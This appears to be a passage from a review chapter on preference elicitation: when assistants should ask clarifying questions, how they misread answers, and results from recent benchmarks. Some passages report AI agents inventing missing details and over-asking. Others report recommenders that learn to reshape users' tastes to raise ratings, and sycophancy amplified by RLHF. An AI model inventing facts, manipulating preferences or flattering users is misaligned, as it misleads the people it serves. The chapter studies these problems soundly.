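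Both values are below the threshold of 0.5, so the rule is to stop after one question. The threshold doesn't have to be exact, since any threshold between 0.39 and 2.20 leads to the same decision.

However, looking only one question ahead can end the conversation too soon. After "tenser", there is a 21% chance that the second answer contradicts the first. The service would then be as uncertain as it was at the start, and a third question would be worth 2.20, or 1.70 after subtracting the 0.50 for asking it. That possibility adds 0.21 × 1.70, or 0.36, to the value of the second question, bringing it to 0.75. This is more than 0.50, so the service should ask again. After "funnier", the same calculation gives only 0.29, so the service should stop.

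These values hold only if slips are independent. If the user may have misunderstood the question, a differently worded one is a better check.

The rule is simpler when there are only two possible actions and either mistake is equally bad. *CAPTURE* (2026), which concerns whether an assistant should accept an apparent change in its user's preferences, proves that asking pays when

$$\text{chance that acting now is wrong} > \text{cost of asking} + \text{chance that the answer is wrong}$$

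with the cost measured as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. If an assistant has a 30% chance of being wrong and users answer wrongly 10% of the time, it should ask only if a question costs less than a fifth as much as a mistake. The proof assumes that the assistant always follows the answer.

### What a question costs

The most obvious drawback of asking questions is the time they take to answer, but the number of questions is a poor measure of that time. A yes-or-no question takes a few seconds, while a question about six unfamiliar films may take a minute.

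Interrupting someone with a question can disrupt their work beyond the time it takes to answer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites older experiments in which the timing of interruptions affected how well people did their tasks, and others that measured how long people took to recover. A question therefore causes little disruption while someone is still typing a request, but much more an hour later, when they have moved on to other work.

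An agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as search) can sometimes avoid interrupting a person with a question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to find the cheapest of four suppliers who can deliver in time, but doesn't know the deadline. It could ask for the deadline, search the purchase documents for it, or start by calculating each supplier's total cost, which doesn't depend on the deadline. When several agents share one person's attention, the alternatives to asking leave more of it for questions that only that person can answer.

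Some users leave instead of answering. If 5% of the film service's users gave up when asked "funnier or tenser?", the service would lose 5% of the recommendation's value of 9.20, or an average of 0.46 per user. That is nearly all of the 0.5 assumed to be lost by asking. Users who stay may start answering carelessly, which makes each further answer less informative than the response model predicts.

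Users' answers also often reveal more than they realise. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a system can infer from a few answers. It used data from 5,652 people in the United States and Britain, who had each answered about 130 questions on subjects such as religion, politics, immigration and ethics. The system learned from some of these people which views tend to go together. For each new person, it built a profile from a few answers and used that profile to steer a language model towards the answers the person would give to other questions.

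Compared with knowing nothing about the person, asking one well-chosen question improved these predictions 43.5% as much as asking every question did, and asking two improved them 70.1% as much. Someone who answers two questions about their values therefore reveals something about many of their other values, without choosing to. When people answered every question, the main dimension of their profile also correlated at 0.49 with their scores on a separate questionnaire about loyalty, authority and purity, which the system had not been given.

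These inferences are far from certain. In a related test, predictions from a person's own profile were only 8.7 percentage points more accurate than predictions from a stranger's. But an inference can harm someone even when it is wrong, for example if a service treats them as religious or hostile to immigration. Xu and colleagues discuss other risks, such as reinforcing people's existing views, but not this one. A designer should count the likely inferences against asking a question, even if the question itself seems harmless.

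### Stopping when answers become less useful

The system in *VISTA* scores each remaining question by how much the answer would reveal about the person's other answers, and stops asking when the best score falls below a set fraction of the first question's score. If the first question scored 0.40 bits and the fraction were 10%, it would stop when the best remaining score fell below 0.04 bits.

On the values survey, the system stopped after an average of 8.1 of the 131 available questions, with 93.5% of the possible improvement. Continuing to ten questions made no significant difference. Xu and colleagues compared this with computerised adaptive testing, a method from examinations that places each person on a single scale and stops when the margin of error is small enough. Adaptive testing stopped after an average of 6.7 questions, with only 31.2% of the improvement. Its estimate was precise,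 but a single scale can't represent someone's views on both religion and economics. A small margin of error is a good reason to stop only if the questions measure the preferences the system will use.

The results varied with the questionnaire. On 33 questions about medicine, science and beliefs about the world, Xu and colleagues' system stopped after about eight with 62.5% of the improvement. The adaptive test did about as well, but its margin of error never became small enough for it to stop, so it used almost all of the ten questions allowed. With simulated food preferences, the adaptive test stopped after 10 of 20 comparisons and Xu and colleagues' system after an average of 14.7, each with over 93% of its own full improvement.

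A relative threshold like this is easy to use because it doesn't require an estimate of how much a question burdens the user. But it also doesn't adjust for the stakes. A system using it would ask as many questions before recommending a film as before recommending an operation if the scores fell at the same rate.

### How well current models choose what to ask

Language models often fail to ask about facts that would change their decisions. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Questions to Decisions* with Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff. The model receives a request and incomplete records. Before submitting a plan, it can question a simulated staff member who knows several further facts.

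In one task, the model plans shared rides for two vehicles. The records are missing two deadlines. Vehicle 1 must return by 10:00, which changes the best plan, and vehicle 2 must return by 10:40, which sounds just as important but makes no difference. Many of the important facts have an irrelevant "twin" like this.

A conventional optimisation program calculates the value of each fact using minimax regret, so a fact that leaves the best plan unchanged has no value, even if it affects the outcome. For example, in a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but leaves the best blend unchanged. The true price of maltose changes the blend, so only the maltose price is worth asking about.

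The value of a fact can also depend on which other facts the model already has. In the ride task, a 25-minute limit on journeys changes the plan only when combined with the other facts, so a model that scored each question separately would skip the one about the limit.

Tang and colleagues scored each plan by its loss, which is 1 if the plan can't be carried out and otherwise the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to 1. Each model could revise a rejected plan twice:

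| Model | Questions per task | First plans that could not be carried out | Loss of first plan | Loss if told every fact | Loss after revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

When the models had all the facts from the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were impossible to carry out, so most of the loss came from missing information rather than poor planning.

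The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan, and 32% to 41% of the irrelevant facts paired with them. On the largest group of tasks, this small difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task there but uncovered only 37% of the facts it needed.

The simulated staff member answered only questions about specific objects, so "any other constraints?" revealed nothing. A real dispatcher might well mention the 10:00 return in reply. This rule makes the test better at showing whether a model can work out what matters, but it probably exaggerates how often a first plan would fail with a cooperative person.

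Developers may also have had little incentive to improve. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) examined a well-known leaderboard for tool-using models. Some of its tasks leave out information so that the model should ask for it, but the official score doesn't count whether the model asks. Liu and Han rescored 223 pairs of requests that differed only in whether a necessary detail was present. The best of seven models in this rescoring, gpt-5.4, acted on 83.4% of the complete requests and refrained from acting on 78.0% of the incomplete ones, but it ranked sixth on the official score.

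Other tests have found that models ask too little. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one test of ten models in which the problem worsened as conversations grew longer, and another in which agents tended to invent missing details. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes part of the problem to training, which mostly rewards models for answering.

### When no answer would help

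Sometimes the user's requirements are impossible to meet, and no question about preferences can change that. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, therefore add a third option, which is to propose relaxing a requirement. Their definitions are:

- **Act** if at least one option is acceptable whatever the missing information turns out to be.
- **Ask** if every possibility has an acceptable option but no option is acceptable in all of them.
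- **Relax** if nothing satisfies the requirements, by proposing the smallest permitted change that makes a solution possible.

The earlier list of student housing can illustrate all three. Suppose the student insists on an unfurnished place less than ten minutes from the university, and the system doesn't know whether she would prefer a studio or an apartment. The right response depends on her budget:

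| Highest rent (francs) | Options that fit | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | None | Propose raising the limit to 600, which allows studio D |
| 600 | D | Recommend D without asking |
| 800 | D and apartment G | Ask whether she prefers a studio or an apartment |

These definitions use neither probabilities nor costs. An assistant following them would ask even if it were 99% sure of the answer and the choice hardly mattered, whereas under the EVOI rule it would act. The two approaches give the same result when one option is best in every case, because the EVOI is then zero.

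Li and colleagues tested strong models on 4,320 problems about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching people. The models made most of their wrong decisions on the half of the problems where acting was correct. GPT-6 Astra made the wrong decision in 14% of those cases, but in less than 1% of the cases where it should have asked a question or relaxed a requirement. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 22% and 4%.

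The models in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* intervened too often, while those in Ask2Decide missed most of what they needed to know. This is probably because it was harder to tell that information was missing in Ask2Decide. The problems in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* state which preference or objective is unsettled, and the model has to recognise when it doesn't matter. In Ask2Decide, the request doesn't mention the vehicle's return time, so the model has to suspect that something is missing. This explanation is tentative because no study has tested both situations with the same models.

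More detailed instructions helped the models handle visible gaps. Li and colleagues told the models exactly what each type of response should contain and asked for supporting evidence, such as the best option under each possible preference. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 97.6%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 85.7% to 94.2%. Writing out the best option under each preference makes it easy to see whether it is always the same. Once the models had detailed instructions, reminding them that they could ask a question or relax a requirement made little difference.

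### Training models to use a few questions well

Training can teach a model which missing details to ask about. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this for image-generation requests. They began with very detailed descriptions of photographs, removed 1 to 15 details from each, and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. The model being trained, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, could then question a simulated user who knew the full description. Its reward was the share of missing details that appeared in its final description.

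When the models could ask as many questions as there were missing details, the original model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained model recovered 78.2%. When they couldn't ask any, the original model recovered 14.8% and the trained model 13.6%, so the trained model had learned to ask better questions rather than make better guesses.

When the model could choose how many questions to ask, it stopped too early and recovered fewer details. This is unsurprising, because during training it had never made that choice and was not penalized for asking questions. The researchers also trained a version with impatient simulated users, who could stop answering at any point. They expected this version to learn to ask the most valuable questions first, but with impatient users it recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the version trained with patient users.

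The trained model also worked better with people. In a preregistered study, 76 participants each tried to recreate six photographs by writing a request and answering up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. With the trained model, the results were closer to the originals, and participants answered an average of 2.81 questions instead of 4.90. Each round took 440 seconds instead of 534, although questions were about 21 words longer and answers about 17 words longer.

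M R and colleagues suggest that people may stop once they feel they have communicated enough. If so, patience depends partly on whether the questions seem useful, which isn't captured by simulating a user with a fixed amount of patience. Participants in the study also had a photograph to copy. Someone with only a vague idea of the picture they want might find the same long questions much harder.

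A different approach trains a model to recognise when a request needs a question at all. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, use disagreement between language models as the signal. Their method for producing training examples works as follows:

1. Five different models answer the same request, and a program groups answers with similar meanings.
2. The program calculates the entropy of the groups. A value of at least 0.45 suggests that the request needs clarification.
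3. Another model judges separately whether the request lacks essential information. If the two signals conflict, a further model decides.
4. If clarification is needed, a model writes three possible questions and simulates an answer to each. The five models then answer again with this new information, and the method keeps the question that reduces their disagreement most.

With this threshold, the method flags every request on which the five models are not unanimous, because even a four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.50 nats.

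Yang and colleagues used about 10,000 of these examples to train a single 8-billion-parameter model, which then works without the others. On three test sets, it judged correctly whether to ask in 81.9%, 87.0% and 65.2% of cases. ClariLM, an earlier method that used about 120,000 examples, scored 81.3%, 89.7% and 64.2%. The new method was therefore about as accurate with about a twelfth of the data. Choosing questions by how much they reduced disagreement helped the model ask about the right kind of information. On the first test set, it did so 55% of the time, compared with 43% for a version trained without this step.

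Neither disagreement between models nor the separate check for missing information measures how much a question would improve the reply. Five models may suggest five different restaurants to someone who would enjoy any of them, or agree on generic advice about back pain for a physiotherapist who needed something more technical. The check for missing information may catch some of these cases.

### What developers tell their models

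Developers' published guidance generally leaves the decision to the model's judgment. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, states that an assistant should consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and ask questions as appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). It gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". This guidance is close to the EVOI rule, since a question matters most when a different intention would call for a different action.

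OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, puts more emphasis on understanding people's intentions in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what someone wants. Better use of context would reduce the need for questions but would also mean relying on more inferences the user hasn't confirmed. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compares the old and new versions and finds them similar in practice.

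Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. Its paper *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Cosmic, a software company, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

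Most of Claude's stops were not about vague requests. A sample of 500,000 completed turns gave these common reasons:

| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

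People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In some of these cases, Claude perhaps should have asked first. But Anthropic warns that Claude may also ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and the data don't measure how often asking was worthwhile. The classifications also came from Claude itself.

### Acting on a stated assumption

An assistant can also act on its best guess, tell the user what it assumed, and offer to change it. If the guess is right, the user doesn't have to do anything. OpenAI's guidance has paired this approach with asking. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" from the February 2025 version.

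In the film example, the service could recommend the comedy and add "I've assumed you want something funny." Suppose a correction costs the user 1, twice as much as answering a question, and leads to the right film. If a share $r$ of suspense-seekers correct the assumption, the average value is

$$0.6\times10+0.4\,\big[9r+2(1-r)\big]=6.8+2.8r$$

Asking first is worth 9.20 − 0.50 = 8.70, so the stated assumption is better if more than about 68% of the people who need to correct it do so.

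The recipe assistant needs a much higher correction rate, so asking is clearly safer here. It could suggest the peanut dish and say that it has assumed no allergies, but with the same values, this would be better than asking only if more than 91% of allergic users noticed and corrected the assumption. That threshold assumes an allergic reaction is valued at −100, and it would be higher for a worse outcome.

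People do not always notice or explain mistakes. Participants in the Attrify study accepted most of the crude definitions the system proposed. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the staff member who knows the missing facts. When the model submitted a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. An assistant that relies on corrections may therefore learn that it was wrong and still need to ask why.

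In Ask2Decide, three of the four models reduced their average loss to 0.13 or less on the easy and medium tasks after at most two rejected plans. On most of the larger tasks, all four still had an average loss between 0.77 and 0.82 after revision. Correction works well when the user can see the problem and the model can easily fix it, but a complex plan may contain several mistakes, and fixing one may not make the plan usable.

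In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This supports acting on assumptions for much everyday work, such as drafting a document or choosing a file format. But a reversible action can still waste time, as when an agent spends an hour building on the wrong assumption. An assistant can avoid most of that waste by asking about the one assumption that would change the whole job before it starts, and stating the smaller ones alongside the result.

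## How systems misread what users want

A system can ask a sensible question at the right moment and still draw the wrong conclusion from the answer, for example by trusting it too much.

### Overconfidence in answers

The film service assumes that users answer "funnier or tenser?" correctly 90% of the time. Suppose the true rate is 60%, perhaps because many people take "tenser" to mean "more stressful". The service still recommends the comedy after "funnier" and the thriller after "tenser", so 60% of users get the film they wanted and 40% get the other one. The expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, which is less than the 7 the service could get by recommending the comedy-thriller without asking.

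If the service used the true rate, the answer "funnier" would raise the probability of humour only to 69%, which is still enough to recommend the comedy. The answer "tenser" would leave the two preferences equally likely, so the service would recommend the comedy-thriller.

| Accuracy the service assumes | True accuracy | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 9.20 |
| 90% | 60% | 6.80 |
| 60% | 60% | 7.28 |
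| 60% | 90% | 8.42 |
| No question asked | – | 7.00 |

Both mistaken assumptions do some harm, but only overconfidence leaves users worse off than if the service had never asked. At the true rate of 60%, the question is worth 0.28, which is less than the 0.5 deducted per question earlier, so a service that included that deduction wouldn't ask it. Repetition makes overconfidence worse. After a user says "funnier" twice, the overconfident service puts the probability of humour at 0.99, when it should be 0.77.

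The service could check its assumption by asking a sample of users the same question twice. If their mistakes are independent, the two answers will agree 82% of the time at 90% accuracy and 52% at 60%. But users who misunderstand a question tend to misunderstand it again, so it is safer to check whether the people who said "funnier" go on to enjoy the comedy.

No response model is exactly right, so it matters how much harm a small error can do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this for systems that infer people's goals from their actions. They proved that when actions vary continuously, a system's estimate of a person's goals can be badly wrong even if the person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts. The squared error can be more than half the largest possible. The proof relies on a person who departs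 from the model at precisely the actions the system happened to record, which is unlikely in practice.

Their second theorem rules out such cases. It assumes, roughly, that making an option more valuable never makes people less inclined to choose it. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big]\le\frac{2}{c}\,D$$

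where $\hat\theta$ is the system's estimate of the goals $\theta^*$, and $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the person's real behaviour differs from the model. For a two-answer question, assuming 90% accuracy when the truth is 60% gives a divergence of 0.31, and when the truth is 80%, only 0.04. Improving a poor response model therefore pays off quickly, even if the model never becomes perfect.

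Hong and colleagues also tested this with recordings of ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before reaching a landing pad off to one side. A system that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land, and its error shrank as the researchers made its model of the players more accurate. This is encouraging for preference elicitation but does not guarantee the same improvement there, because the evidence comes from actions instead of answers and the condition behind the theorem fails in some simple tasks.

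The type of mistake matters as well as its size. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases. Wrongly assuming the standard noisy-but-rational model did much more harm than the differences between the biases. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further off. Under the standard model, this is evidence that the two rewards are worth nearly the same.

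Two more recent papers identify further problems. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like. Someone may quickly settle on a favourite and reveal almost nothing about how they rank the rest, so a system can't recover their full preferences without stronger assumptions about how they choose. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) considers how many comparisons are needed to rank $n$ items. When pairs are chosen at random, departures from the logistic model raise this number from the order of $n\log n$ to the order of $n^2$. For 500 items, ignoring constants, that is an increase from about 3,100 comparisons to 250,000. Choosing the pairs carefully can avoid this increase if the designer knows the size of the departure.

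### Preferences that form during the questions

All these results assume that people have a settled preference and report it imperfectly. In the 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic cast doubt on this with pairs of bets, one offering a high chance of a small prize and the other a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second when pricing each separately. No single utility function fits both answers. One explanation is that thinking about a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the odds. Slovic later argued that people often construct their preferences while answering, using whatever the question brings to mind.

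A recommender that collects ratings and one that collects choices could rank items differently for the same person. Asking more questions of either type would make each ranking more precise but would not bring the two rankings closer together.

Information on the screen can also affect the answers people give. *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley et al., 2003) found that when a recommender displayed its predicted rating, people shifted their own ratings towards it, whether or not it was accurate. They could also tell, however, when a system was manipulating its predictions. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius et al., 2013) examined the effect in three laboratory experiments, two of them about television programmes, and found that it was linear over the range tested, so doubling the error in a prediction roughly doubled the shift in people's ratings.

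When displayed predictions pull users' ratings towards them, a recommender looks more accurate than it is. Suppose someone would have given a film three stars, but the service displays a prediction of four, and this pulls the rating 30% of the way towards it. The person then gives 3.3 stars. The service records an error of 0.7 instead of 1, and learns from a rating that its own prediction inflated.

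The simplest remedy is to hide predictions until people have rated the item, but this often isn't possible because people see a recommendation before they watch the film. If the service's designers know how strongly predictions pull ratings toward them, they can correct the ratings afterwards. For example, if a prediction of 4 pulls ratings 30% of the way toward it, a submitted rating of 3.3 is corrected to (3.3 − 0.3 × 4) / 0.7 = 3. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* explores an algorithm that adjusts biased ratings after people submit them. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, looked instead for ways to display predictions so that they influence people less.

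Correcting for the influence of a displayed rating assumes that the user has an uninfluenced rating to recover. That is reasonable for a film they saw last night and remember well, but for a film they only half remember, the displayed rating may be part of how they form an opinion. A designer who suspects this can ask about the same preference in two different ways and treat it as settled only if the answers agree.

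### What people do and what they say they want

Platforms that rank posts and videos rarely ask users what they want. They rely instead on revealed preference, treating clicks, replies and time spent as evidence. Stated preference is what people say they want when asked.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when they were hoping someone would take it away. With a bowl of salad, the host would probably be right to refill it. The platform in their model aims only to improve its users' wellbeing, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour rather than from greed.

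Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a considered side. An item is worth $v$ on average to the considered side while its interest lasts, and the time spent on it would be worth $W$ elsewhere. After each item, there is a probability $q$ that the considered side is still interested. There is also a probability $p$ that the impulsive side carries on regardless, which the researchers call the content's "moreishness". The averages for one visit are

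$$\text{utility}=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}\qquad\qquad\text{items viewed}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In each formula, the first term covers the time when the content is still worthwhile, and the second covers the scrolling afterwards. If the utility would be negative, the user's considered side stays away, so the user views nothing.

With $v=1.5$, $W=1$ and $q=0.9$, making the content more moreish has these effects:

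| Moreishness $p$ | Items viewed | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Engagement rises steadily while the user gets less and less from each visit, until the user suddenly leaves. If the platform had instead reached 14 items per session by making content that stayed interesting for longer, with no moreishness, utility would have risen to 7. Session length alone can't show whether utility rose to 7 or fell to 1.

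Moreish content isn't always bad, because things that are hard to put down may also be better. Suppose the average value of an item, $v$, rises with its moreishness, $p$, so that $v=1.5+0.4p$. Utility then peaks at 6, when $p$ is 0.5 and visits last 11 items. If a platform kept raising $p$ until engagement peaked, visits would last nearly 19 items and utility would be zero.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured the gap between what Twitter showed users and what they wanted to see in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw the two sets mixed together and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

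Users rated tweets from the engagement-based timeline slightly higher overall than those from the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much ratings typically vary). But they rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower. The engagement-based ranking also selected tweets that expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24 SD). Twitter's own tests had found that this timeline made people spend more time on the site, so for political content, time spent conflicted with stated preferences.

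The same data give a reason not to rely only on stated preferences. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's twenty or so tweets by what the user had said they wanted. The new timeline was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility without increasing users' exposure to their own side. Results might differ with a full catalogue, since each user's set of tweets was small and half of it came from the engagement-based timeline.

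Revealed preferences have the advantage that people give something up when they choose, which they don't do when they answer a survey. People also describe themselves inaccurately, like the participant in the GATE study who broke their own rule about email addresses. Stated preferences, however, can reflect what someone would choose after thinking about it. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that these considered preferences are the ones that count, though someone who enjoys an evening of silly videos and disapproves of it the next morning might reasonably disagree.

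Platforms have far more clicks than survey answers, so it helps to know which behaviour predicts those answers. Milli and colleagues describe earlier work that counts passive engagement only to the extent that it predicts what users say they value, and another method based on when people return. Return visits make sense as a signal in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where impulse prolongs a visit but considered judgment determines whether it starts. They are less reliable if opening the app has become a habit.

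### Profiles that go out of date

A preference that a user stated accurately may no longer hold six months later. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes to discuss philosophy through Socratic questions. After becoming a chief executive, she prefers direct frameworks but never says so. If she then asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, an assistant that replies with more questions is correctly remembering her old preference but not giving her the kind of reply she now wants.

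To find out how often this happens, researchers followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants described an experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of the experiences, two to five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Large changes are fairly common, but an assistant that assumed preferences had changed this much after every experience would usually be wrong.

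One benchmark contains 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation. For each question, a model picks which of five replies suits the user's current preference. If that preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old one. The best of 25 models chose correctly 52.8% of the time, and ten did worse than the 20% expected from guessing.

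Those low scores are mostly not due to outdated preferences. The researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without seeing the history, so the questions are hard by design. Accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, and wrong answers matched the old preference 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly.

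In a smaller test of 200 questions, the researchers gave two newer models only the relevant conversations, including the one about the life event. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised the scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. This suggests that the models often failed to infer the change even when they were given the evidence for it.

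Li and colleagues tried four ways of retrieving selected messages from old conversations, and all of them lowered accuracy on preferences that had changed. A search for the user's preferred conversation style tends to miss a message about a new job, because the message doesn't mention conversation styles.

Stating a change plainly doesn't always help weaker models. In an example from *When Context Changes* (2026), a user says that visual explanations work best, later says they prefer reading, and then adds that "visual" was an earlier choice that no longer applies. When asked for the user's current preference, the small model Qwen2.5-7B answered "visual". Moving this kind of reminder closer to the question raised the model's rate of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7%, although GPT-4o gave none in either position.

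One remedy is to record how memories depend on one another. *PACMI* (2026) describes a memory system that does this. When one memory goes out of date, the system also re-examines those that relied on it, such as restaurant suggestions or assumptions about a commute. It keeps the old memories as history instead of deleting them. *STALE* (2026) tests whether assistants can infer such connections when they are not stated in the conversation.

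An assistant can also become less certain over time and ask again. Suppose the film service estimates a 93% chance that a user wants humour, and that each major life event has a 17.5% chance of making the two preferences equally likely again. (The 17.5% figure is only illustrative here, because the study measured groups of preferences.) One event lowers the service's estimate to 86% and raises the value of asking again from 0.03 to 0.39. A second event lowers the estimate to 79% and raises the value to 0.85. If the burden of a question is 0.5, the service should wait until after the second event to ask.

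### Profiles applied where they don't belong

A preference can be current but irrelevant to the request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan et al., 2026) describes a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep. Because the preference and the request both concern audio, the assistant retrieves the preference from memory and recommends fast tracks.

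Feng and colleagues gave models a request and one stored preference, and asked whether the preference should determine the reply, contribute to it or play no part. When it should have played no part, people recognised this 86% of the time. Although the prompt told the models to judge whether the preference applied, DeepSeek-V3 recognised this 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5-7B 6%. The researchers suggest that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The three larger models fit that pattern, but Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest, had the lowest score.

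*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a memory system lowered models' scores by 26.2% to 61.1% on a test of how well they avoid inappropriate personalisation. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a model with no memories can't bring up an irrelevant one, so comparing memory systems is more informative. With GPT-4o-mini, a simple system that retrieves past messages scored 56 out of 100 on this test and correctly answered 49% of questions about past conversations. A more elaborate system, MEMOS, answered 78% correctly but scored only 42 on the test. A developer who tested only recall would choose MEMOS without noticing that it is worse at avoiding inappropriate personalisation.

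Hu and colleagues traced the problem to two causes. The memory systems returned something even when nothing relevant existed, and the models gave more than twice as much attention to the memories as to the user's request, after adjusting for length. Filtering or compressing the memories helped only partly, and often made legitimate personalisation worse.

Feng and colleagues had more success by having the model consider why the user phrased the request as they did. The reasoning follows Bayes' rule. Suppose the stored preference implies an 80% chance that the user wants rhythmic music and a 20% chance that they want something calm. Someone who wanted calm music might well ask for help sleeping, say with probability 0.5, while someone who wanted rhythmic music would hardly ever do so, say with probability 0.02. The probability of calm music is then

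$$\frac{0.2\times0.5}{0.2\times0.5+0.8\times0.02}=0.86$$

The user's own words outweigh the profile, as they should. The method improved models' judgments of how to use a preference by about 35% and fixed nearly 80% of the failures the researchers had collected from a large commercial assistant.

### Systems that change what people want

A user's preferences can change for reasons outside the system. A recommender can also change them, and may score better for doing so.

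Suppose a film service has excellent comedies, worth 10 each to people who want humour, but its best thrillers are worth only 7 each to people who want suspense. A user who wants suspense and watches ten thrillers gets a total of 70. If the service shows this user ten comedies instead, the first three are worth only 2 each. But if the user has come to prefer comedy by then, the next seven are worth 10 each, which brings the total to 76. A service that maximises total ratings will choose the comedies, even though they are worth only 20 judged by what the user wanted at the start.

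A service that learns by trial and error and is rewarded for ratings over several months could learn to change a user's taste, even if nobody intended it and the service had no representation of that strategy. The later ratings would be sincere, so checking them for accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

A service that looks only one recommendation ahead would not steer people towards comedy, because the thriller is always the better choice for tonight. Looking only one step ahead is a weakness when choosing questions, but here it protects the user. Judging everything by the user's original preferences would also prevent the steering, but it would count against a service that helped someone discover jazz. Micah Carroll and colleagues compared several such rules in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They found that each either allowed undesirable influence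 or was too cautious, so a designer has to decide which changes in preferences are acceptable before measuring whether the system serves them.

### Telling people what they want to hear

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when disagreement would serve them better. Ordinary training on people's choices can produce it, because RLHF amplifies slight preferences. With the penalty weight used earlier, an agreeable style that wins 55% of comparisons goes from half of all replies to 88%.

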